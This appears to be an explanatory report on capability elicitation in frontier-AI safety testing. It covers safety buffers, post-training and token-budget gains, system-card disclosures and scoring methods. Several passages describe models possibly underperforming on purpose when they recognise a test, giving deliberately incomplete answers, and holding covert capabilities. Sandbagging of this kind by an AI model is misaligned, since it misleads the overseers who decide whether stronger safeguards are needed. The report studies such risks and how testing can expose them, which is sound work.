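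Each of these gains is larger than 1.5, and most are larger than six. Comparing them directly with Anthropic's buffer is unfair to Anthropic, because most of the estimates start from a model without any such help, whereas Anthropic's testers were supposed to be using the best techniques already. The step-by-step verifier is the closest match to the gains the buffer had to cover, because its factor of 8 was in addition to the gain from an earlier technique that did the same job. It helped with maths, and nobody knows whether a comparable technique would help as much with a weapon.

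A multiple can also be large because extra training compute does little for a particular test, which makes any improvement look enormous. One version of the calculation gives a 1.2-million-fold gain for two techniques combined on a maths test, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of their own figures implausibly high. They also suspect that several techniques used together give less than the product of their separate gains. But they found that larger models often benefit more from a technique than smaller ones, so measurements on old models may underestimate the gains for new ones.

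METR (2024) ran its own experiment with 195 fairly easy tasks for AI agents, such as building a small web server, fixing a faulty one and answering hard science questions. In the same simple scaffold, GPT-4 straight from its main training run solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. The improvement came entirely from OpenAI's further training, and METR compared it to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

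METR itself then tried to raise the score by improving the prompts and tools and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The agent's score rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the gain could have been luck. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to work as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, since it had no access to the weights and had not tried several obvious techniques.

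A rough conversion puts METR's result in Anthropic's unit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If OpenAI's gain of 26 points corresponds to a tenfold increase in compute, METR's 8 points correspond to an increase of 10^(8/26), or about two times. That would be within a buffer of six but above the leftover 1.5. The compute figures are outsiders' guesses, however, and the 8 points might be noise. METR also pointed out that dangerous tasks may be further from what OpenAI had already trained the model to do, which would leave more to gain from later work.

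### Newer models gain more from longer runs

The most striking measurements from 2026 come from letting a model work for longer. Evaluators limit how long a model works with a budget of tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual amount, on tests of software, maths, medicine and expert knowledge. The models could summarize their earlier work when they ran out of memory, and could submit up to 999 answers. The paper also includes results from two sets of UK AISI's cyber tests, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

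Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple, so a skilled attacker might gain more. In their cyber tests, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. Real hackers usually get this feedback too, so it does not make the results unrealistic.

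AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the cyber gain as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget for each task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had estimated that the best models' horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so raising the budget for existing models lengthened the horizon as much as about 13 months of progress in new models would at that rate.

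A developer could have bought those tokens during its own tests, so part of this gain is ordinary under-elicitation. It also counts as a later gain because, as AISI points out, falling token prices put larger budgets within more people's reach. Attackers don't need to invent anything to get it. In tests on two simulated networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special technical skill from the operator.

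AISI and the security firm Irregular separately found that newer models could make use of more tokens than older ones. If that continues, a fixed buffer based on the gains of last year's models will be too small for this year's, even if attackers become no more skilled.

The gain also depends on the kind of task. On difficult medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Someone asking about laboratory work usually cannot check an answer that way, so a developer may need a larger allowance for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. The medical result is only indirect evidence for this, since answering a patient's questions is quite different from planning an experiment.

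Evidence on scaffolds is mixed. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) argues that developers now train their models in the loop of planning, running and debugging code that scaffolds used to supply, so a specialized scaffold adds less to a strong model than to a weak one, at least for machine-learning engineering. Starace expected the same for general-assistant tasks but found otherwise. Both results could be right if developers have trained their models more thoroughly for coding than for browsing the web and reading files. In that case, a developer could justify a small allowance for scaffolds only on tasks close to those it has trained the model to do, which presumably don't include dangerous ones.

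It is also unclear what unit the buffer should be measured in. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares raw models with the best fine-tuned models built on the same amount of compute. Raw models with more compute sometimes scored lower than raw models with less, while the best scores after fine-tuning rose much more steadily. A company that tests a half-trained model before fine-tuning it may therefore misjudge how far the model is from T.

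The same work suggests another way to choose a buffer. A developer could look up the scores that the best fine-tuned models of a given size eventually reached and assume that its own model will match them. This would be better than treating the test-day score as final, but the record covers only techniques that people have already tried, on public tests of ordinary skills.

### From a buffer to a forecast

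Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, in the same update that removed the 1% figure. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" a model needed. It still considered such a buffer an aspirational goal.

The measurements support Anthropic's view of the science. Estimates of later gains range from about a factor of two to more than 67, depending on the technique and the test, and no study has measured them for weapons work. But not knowing the right size for a buffer is a reason to choose a generous one, and Anthropic could have kept its factor of six as a minimum. That would have caused more false alarms, each of which could have led to a pause in training, and Anthropic was already worried that tests fixed in advance could be far too cautious.

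Instead of using the buffer, Anthropic had to show under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It defined widely accessible techniques as those a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. Anthropic also allowed for the possibility that customers would modify the model through its fine-tuning products, or that a thief would improve it in the months after the test. It acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

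Much depends on how "surprising" is interpreted. Someone who has read the survey by Davidson and colleagues should not be surprised by another technique that improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, but an optimist could call the same improvement a surprise afterward and say that the original assessment was sound.

The policy kept the fourfold interval for effective compute, but measured new elicitation methods in six-month periods because Anthropic had no metric for their effect. The amount of progress in six months can vary widely, as AISI's cyber tests show. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could restore a little of the old buffer by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

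The forecasts were to cover how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks in the next round of tests. Anthropic called them informal and hoped to improve them until people could rely on them to judge risk, which implies that they were not yet reliable enough for that. The company promised to release "key materials" from its evaluations, with sensitive information removed, but did not specifically commit to publishing the forecasts, so outsiders might be unable to check them. The July 2026 policy sets no buffer and no longer requires such forecasts.

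Published forecasts of AI progress show how hard it is to predict capability gains. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. Three months later it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over six months, the time horizon would grow by about 70% at the earlier rate and about 140% at the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. These estimates concern successive models rather than later gains in a single model, for which forecasters have much less data.

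The size of the token budget also affects the forecast. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A forecaster who used only the tests with the smaller budget would have expected slower progress than people with larger budgets would see. AISI kept the smaller budget because, without it, the models it tested passed so many tasks that it could no longer calculate a time horizon.

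Early forecasts of gains from elicitation came with warnings about their reliability. In *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel built on the survey by Davidson and colleagues, but warned that their work was incomplete and included "not always well-justified" guesses. METR offered its 2024 results as a basis for very approximate estimates of how well a model would do after more elicitation. It warned that the tasks might have suited GPT-4 agents too well, which would exaggerate the gains, and that people with better access could probably achieve more.

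Forecasts of what longer runs will achieve may be more useful. On cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A developer could combine those figures with the falling price of tokens to estimate when a particular attack will become affordable. AISI is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Neither method would account for a new technique that lets the agent do the same work with far fewer tokens.

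### Applying the safeguards without proof

A developer that doesn't trust its buffer or its forecasts can act as if the model had already crossed the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this in doubtful cases. In a footnote, the company said there might be a long period when models were "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk.

Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, for biological and chemical risks, and with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, for cyberattacks. In both cases, OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High threshold because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Astra was also a doubtful case in August 2026, and a month later OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

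If the invented developer applies the stronger safeguards from the start, later gains largely stop being a problem for this threshold. It no longer matters whether the model solves seven networks or fourteen, or whether somebody gets it to sixteen next spring. The developer also has nothing to gain from a half-hearted test. The safeguards still have to work and suit what the model can do, since safeguards designed for a model that helps amateurs may not be enough for one that helps experts.

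The developer then has to show that the model is below the next threshold. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to follow an upgrade to ASL-3 with another assessment, to confirm that the model did not need the ASL-4 safeguards. For weapons, this meant assessing how much the model could help state programs with expert teams, rather than near-amateurs. Testers will find it hard to match such a program, and harder still to predict what the program will achieve with the model a year later.

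Some of the ASL-3 safeguards also depended on the result of that harder test. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target the company from the attackers its ASL-3 security was meant to stop, because the follow-up assessment should confirm that the model would not help those states much. If testers under-elicited the model at the higher threshold, Anthropic could end up protecting a model useful to such a state with security that the state could get past.

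The time gained can be short. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical for cyberattacks in about seven months. Results on AISI's simulated networks improved just as fast. In AISI's tests of models released up to February 2026, the best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a version of Claude Mythos Preview, which came out that April, was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

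Caution also becomes more disruptive at each higher threshold. For a lower threshold, a company may have to block some requests and annoy some legitimate researchers. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI had to hold up research projects until they met a tougher security standard. The more disruptive the safeguards, the more a company stands to gain from finding that it can rule the threshold out. A policy of treating doubtful cases as dangerous is therefore hardest to maintain at the highest thresholds, where the tests are also least conclusive.

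Google DeepMind has used a less drastic step than treating a model as dangerous. It sets an alert threshold below the level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, although the company judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards. The alert threshold gives the company time to prepare, but it is another buffer, so the company still has to estimate how much the model could gain before the safeguards are ready.

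## What published test reports say about the effort made

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Outsiders can use it to check whether the developer tried as hard as it promised to draw out dangerous capabilities. To judge a low score, they need to know which version of the model the testers used, whether it could refuse, what tools and scaffold it had, how many attempts it got and how long each could run.

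Details about elicitation effort matter most when a developer uses a test score to rule out a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with its safeguards for the Critical level in cyberattacks and the High level in biological and chemical weapons. It also concluded that Astra was below Critical for those weapons and below High for AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Poor elicitation could have made those last two conclusions wrong.

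### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tried several elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It calls the results a lower bound and warns that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability. This warning covers all the capability tests, so readers can't use it to tell which scores most understate what the model could do. The card gives more detail on individual tests, but much more for some than for others.

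| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Refusals | Tools and scaffold | Attempts and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology, High level** (four question sets) | Counted as correct answers in an adjusted score | Not described | Not described |
| **Biology, Critical level** (four prediction tasks) | Helpful-only model also tested | Python for some tasks, with web search or specialist biology models | Not described |
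| **ExploitBench** (41 known browser-engine flaws) | Not described | Source code, debuggers and other development tools | Five attempts per flaw |
| **ExploitGym** (869 known flaws) | Not described | Source code and build materials, no internet | A cap on tokens, no time limit |
| **SRE-Bench** (262 programs to reverse engineer) | Not described | The programs and supporting files | Results for one attempt and for four |
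| **Attacks on a browser and an operating system** | Not described | OpenAI's Codex scaffold, web access, up to 64 subagents | 29 hours plus 12 for the browser, under 12 for the operating system |

OpenAI gives the most detail about attempts and running time for its hacking tests, in which Astra succeeded. For biology, where OpenAI ruled out the Critical threshold, it reports which versions it tested and some of the tools, but not the prompts or the number of attempts. Full details would be more useful for the biology result than for the hacking result.

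One biology task shows why the missing details matter. OpenAI gave Astra measurements for 5,000 variants of the outer shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, and asked it to predict how well another 1,100 would package DNA. Astra scored 0.528, below the alarm level of 0.600. It had Python and web search but worked on a machine with ordinary processors. An expert with money could rent graphics chips and have Astra train a specialised predictor, which might raise the score to the alarm level.

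Astra was further from the alarm level on two other tasks. It scored 0.40 against an alarm level of 0.60 when predicting the effects of changes to a human protein, and the helpful-only model scored 0.45 against 0.75 when predicting which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells. A missed technique would have to raise these scores a lot for them to reach the alarm levels. However, OpenAI called its alarm levels preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

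OpenAI does not mention fine-tuning on dangerous tasks when it describes the biology and cyber tests. This is consistent with its framework, which adjusts fine-tuning to the access it expects attackers to have.

In the longest hacking test, OpenAI's experts had Astra try to hack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself, called subagents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. The experts asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

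Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra had no internet access in these tests, though it did in those run by OpenAI's experts, and the targets may also have differed in difficulty, so effort alone may not explain the different outcomes. Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's result could have wrongly concluded that Astra could not break into well-defended software.

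Even OpenAI's long test may understate what a skilled attacker could do with Astra. OpenAI notes that people who use agents to look for security flaws usually direct them and stop them from following dead ends. OpenAI banned such help in the test because it wanted to know what Astra could do alone.

### What refusals do to the scores

OpenAI's biology results show how much refusals can lower a score. Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions about laboratory know-how, or 63.33%, which is below the alarm level of 80%. It refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers to another 16. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%, and OpenAI used this higher score to conclude that Astra was above the alarm level.

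SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, handles refusals differently in its own tests of Astra. It leaves out the questions the model refuses and calculates the share of the rest it gets right. Applied to OpenAI's 60 questions, that method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Both methods put Astra above the alarm level here, but if a model refused mostly the hard questions, one method could put it above that level and the other below.

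OpenAI describes its adjusted score as a conservative upper bound. That is fair for refusals, since the model can't do better than answer every refused question correctly. But the adjustment doesn't account for questions the model tried and got wrong, some of which it might have answered correctly with a better prompt or a search tool.

A model may also do badly without openly refusing. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of how it checked for this. Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, covering two partly trained versions of the model, the final version and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or unhelpfulness. This check takes little effort and can find scores that understate a capability, but only if the grader detects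 that a model is holding back.

### How Anthropic rules out the higher threshold

Anthropic relies less on a single threshold. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Anthropic explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

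This argument depends on how well Anthropic drew out Mythos 5.1's capabilities. If the weaknesses seen in Mythos 5.1 came from a poor scaffold, and the testers used a similar one for Opus 5.5, they would have repeated the mistake. A scaffold can probably supply a missing tool more easily than it can fix a weakness such as poor scientific judgement, so this kind of evidence may still be more reliable than a score just below an alarm level.

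Anthropic describes some of its elicitation in the same summary. It tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. It also tested how well a helpful-only version of the model could run a covert influence campaign. That version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

A later exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 shows what can go wrong in a labor-intensive test. Anthropic, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asked teams of experts to work with the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model was below the CB-2 threshold.

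The teams also had serious operational problems. Anthropic attributed these partly to its products and the model's use of tools, not necessarily to the model's capability. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers need to know how much better the teams would have done with working tools. Mowshowitz agreed with the CB-2 decision but wanted to know what result would have led to a different decision.

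In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being caught. It lists as one limitation of this argument that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

### Which version the testers used

A test score may not apply to the product that customers get. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more parallel computing for each request. OpenAI tests Pro separately when it thinks the difference could materially affect the risk. Reusing results saves time, but the extra computing can itself draw out capabilities, so a result that rules out a dangerous capability in GPT-5.5 may not hold for Pro.

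Differences between the tested and released versions of a model can also make a test more cautious. According to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. If the stronger version failed a task, that would be good evidence that the released version would fail too, provided that METR elicited the stronger version's capabilities well.

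The version of a model being tested can also change during testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested with OpenAI's separate biology filters off, that rarely refused to help get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' checks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on that task. The second variant's results alone would not show whether the model could do the task. SecureBio also tested a version without biological safeguards, which avoids this problem.

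GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's High-level biology tests, while one outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, citing OpenAI's finding that it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. That is possible, but the two groups may instead have measured different skills or used different methods to draw them out. Readers would need detailed accounts of both sets of tests to tell.

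A small reporting mistake can also mislead readers. Anthropic corrected one section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publication, replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". Readers of the original wording might have expected a longer run to raise the score, when the model had already been allowed to run longer.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

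OpenAI went much further than usual in testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They did this because attackers could do the same once they had the weights, and OpenAI could not take the weights back.

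For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The model could browse the web during this training. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on practice break-ins. They then compared the results with those of other companies' open models and OpenAI's own closed model o3.

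The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

The study addresses a weakness of ordinary tests, because the testers did what they feared an attacker would do. But the comparison with o3 is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI judged o3 correctly. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman points out that o3 had matched or beaten human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain why it thought o3 had not yet reached that point.

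### A comparison with a reporting standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how much companies disclose about their chemical and biological tests. It compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and others had recently proposed. The companies could not have followed the standard because their reports predate it. These reports were also among the most detailed available, so a typical report from that period probably disclosed less.

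Under STREAM, a developer reporting on elicitation should name the exact version tested, say which safety measures were active and how the testers dealt with them, and describe the techniques in enough detail. None of the three companies fully described its elicitation procedures for any of the tests. None gave an example question or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion about the model.

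Scores varied even within a report. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Combining the best example of each practice from all the reports would at least partly meet 16 of 23 criteria. The companies could therefore have improved a good deal by adopting one another's practices, except on elicitation procedures, which no report described in full.

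The scoring involved judgement. Two analysts assessed most tests separately, then all three researchers discussed disagreements and occasionally voted. They also sent their conclusions to the companies' safety teams for comment. The comparison measures disclosure rather than test quality, so it cannot show that any company did a poor job of drawing out its model's capabilities.

Readers can miss a model's improvement when a report doesn't explain how the test format might affect scores. On a virology test where the model picks a single correct answer, OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models had reached its practical ceiling. OpenAI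 had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the scores, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

### Whether later reports improved

OpenAI's reporting has improved since o3. For Astra, it used SecureBio's preferred format for the virology test, compared the score with that of 36 human experts and published the alarm level. It gives both raw and refusal-adjusted scores, reports some results for a helpful-only model and sometimes states the number of attempts. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also showed how performance changed with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem. This helps readers see whether a score was still rising when the test ended.

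OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This partly addresses an earlier complaint from Stein-Perlman, who had found it hard to tell which tests Anthropic's safety conclusions depended on.

But another team could not use OpenAI's account of Astra's elicitation to repeat the tests, especially in biology. OpenAI has made only partial progress on the item that all three companies did worst on in 2025.

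Progress also differs between companies. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. He was harsher about Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, writing in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google repeatedly described a test and said it had learned a lot, then withheld the results. He found several cases of this in Anthropic's card too, despite its 150 pages.

### What outsiders can't see, and why

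Stein-Perlman's main complaint about elicitation is that it is "mostly hidden from people on the outside". He thought the companies were underestimating their models but admitted that nobody could analyse this systematically from public information. He called his examples cherry-picked, so they are weak evidence of how common poor elicitation is, but he could hardly have drawn a fair sample from tests whose methods the companies had not described.

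In one of his examples, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills when it gave the model one attempt. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. A reader who didn't know the number of attempts could not have interpreted either figure.

Stein-Perlman also criticised Anthropic for unexplained changes. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that one set of biology tests was too easy for the results to rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold without mentioning that warning. On another test, it said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. Stein-Perlman suspected weaker elicitation, but allowed that Anthropic might have had a good reason.

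Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, or describe how the attacks worked, because people might still be using unpatched versions. A published prompt that gets a model to design a pathogen could also be misused. Developers may also worry that published questions will end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test.

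Reed and colleagues suggest ways around both problems. A company can publish one example question with the dangerous parts removed. When it must keep something secret, an outside party can confirm that the testers did what the company claims, which STREAM accepts in place of publication. Google could ask the government testers it already works with to provide this confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the company highlighted its collaboration with the US government on testing before release.

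Much of the missing information is safe to publish, because the number of attempts, the token budget and the hours testers spent improving a scaffold would not teach anyone to make a weapon. UK AISI gave such figures for a simulated company network that it had expected to defeat every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours and $168 in tokens. AISI still described the results as a minimum.

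For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for jailbreaks, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years. It could also report the computing time it uses to elicit dangerous capabilities.

A company might also want to keep a good scaffold secret from its competitors. That could justify withholding the code, but the company could still say how many engineers worked on the scaffold, for how long, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

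## The criticism that too little was tried

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how hard the testers tried. Occasionally, though, someone else runs the same test, or the developer scores it again, and the new result is far higher. AI Lab Watch cites three such cases, involving Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the Meta case, testers clearly missed a capability because they left out obvious techniques. In the other two, much of the difference may come from how the testers counted repeated attempts.

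### Meta's hacking test

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, the benchmark in the earlier Naptime example. All the models scored low, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence against it. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received the source code of a small program and had to reply immediately with an input that would exploit a fault in the code. The model could not run the program, and the required answer format left no room for reasoning.

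Glazunov and Brand first repeated the test with Meta's prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1 on the buffer-overflow tasks, close to the 0.05 Meta had reported. They then ran the same model in Naptime, their own scaffold, which let it look up parts of the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and have its attacks checked automatically. With these tools, the model solved every task within ten attempts.

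AI Lab Watch cites this jump from 5% to 100%. The comparison is good because the model and the tasks stayed the same and the second team roughly reproduced the first team's result. But the model came from OpenAI, so the case shows a weakness in Meta's test and doesn't directly show how capable Meta's own models were.

AI Lab Watch calls Meta's reasoning "totally wrong" but accepts that the model had no dangerous hacking abilities, which seems fair. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they would matter to the daily work of security researchers. The test puzzles always contain a fault, and the model can always reach it by typing something into the program. Meta may well have been right about the models of 2024, but a test that scored a model at 0.05 when it could reach 1.00 was poor evidence for that. According to Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch,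 Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation in its next version of the tests, but used the same method again.

Naptime did not help every model. With 20 attempts, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 with Naptime at first, but as much as 0.72 after the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. Without that sentence, they would have missed most of what Gemini 1.5 Flash could do. A tester who tried Naptime only on GPT-3.5 Turbo could have concluded that scaffolds made no difference.

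The gains were also smaller on a second set of tasks, in which the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.16 with Meta's prompt to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Part of that gain came from a tool the researchers added to the test, which makes memory faults crash a program more reliably. With that tool and 20 attempts, the model scored 0.42 without Naptime. The researchers then found that some programs had an accidental flaw that made them easy to crash. After they removed it, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 with Naptime and from 0.42 to 0.32 without it. Naptime still helped a good deal, but a critic who quoted only the 0.76 would have exaggerated what Meta had missed.

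### Two scores on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's set of research engineering tasks, in which a model has to improve machine-learning code. Anthropic ran a modified version of four of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to the model's system card. The model averaged 0.24, on a scale where 0 matches the solution it starts from and 1 matches an expert's solution.

According to AI Lab Watch, its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks. Anthropic considered the difference between the two models to be within the noise, but the difference between the two testers was ten times as large. If that larger difference came entirely from elicitation, we could learn very little about either model from Anthropic's result.

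Anthropic attributed the mismatch with METR's scores to "internal infrastructural differences", while Stein-Perlman suspected weaker elicitation. But METR's scoring method also produces higher numbers than averaging, which Anthropic used. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains that METR divides a model's time budget into shorter runs and keeps the best result. For DeepSeek-V3, an eight-hour budget meant the best of 16 half-hour runs. The length and number of runs vary by model.

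Reporting the best of several runs instead of the average can raise a score considerably. Suppose a model scores 0.5 in four runs out of ten and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.20. If testers keep the best of eight runs, the expected score is 0.49, because the chance that all eight score 0 is 0.6^8, or less than 2%. Two testers with identical scaffolds, one reporting the average and the other the best of eight, would therefore report figures very like Anthropic's and METR's.

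This doesn't prove that the real gap arose that way, because METR may also have had a much better scaffold. Stein-Perlman acknowledged elsewhere that METR's reporting method seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it, so his comparison can't separate the two explanations. Anthropic could have separated them by running METR's scaffold next to its own, or by publishing the best of several runs alongside the average. OpenAI had done something similar for o1 when it reported results from a publicly available scaffold on a set of software tasks.

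How far the model seems to be from human performance also depends on which human score it is compared with. Anthropic called 0.24 "well below human performance", on a scale where 1 stands for an expert's solution. But METR's experts averaged only 0.64 on RE-Bench in eight hours, and a score of 0.51 would not be very far below that. This comparison is rough, because the experts' average isn't for the same four tasks and the 0.51 may come from a different time budget.

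METR's scores aren't necessarily the most a model can do either. On METR's general tasks for AI agents, DeepSeek-V3 did significantly better after METR replaced an older scaffold with one called Triframe, in which the model drafts a plan, proposes six commands and carries out the one it rates highest. On RE-Bench, a different scaffold worked better than Triframe. METR admits that it spent less time on eliciting DeepSeek-V3 than on other models. It guesses at one point that much more effort, such as fine-tuning the model to work as an agent, wouldn't change the results significantly, but later guesses that basic training of that kind could significantly improve the model's abilities as an agent.

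### One try or several

According to AI Lab Watch, the score on Google DeepMind's AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 because the scoring method changed, not because the prompt or scaffold improved.

If p is again the chance of success in one attempt, the earlier formula for a run of failures gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 15% of single attempts has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. So if DeepMind's first score was the success rate for single attempts, and that rate was about the same on every task, repetition alone could account for the whole rise. AI Lab Watch doesn't give the number of attempts, so this calculation is only a check that the figures are plausible.

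| Chance of success in one attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| **5%** | 19% | 40% | 79% |
| **10%** | 34% | 65% | 96% |
| **20%** | 59% | 89% | 99.9% |

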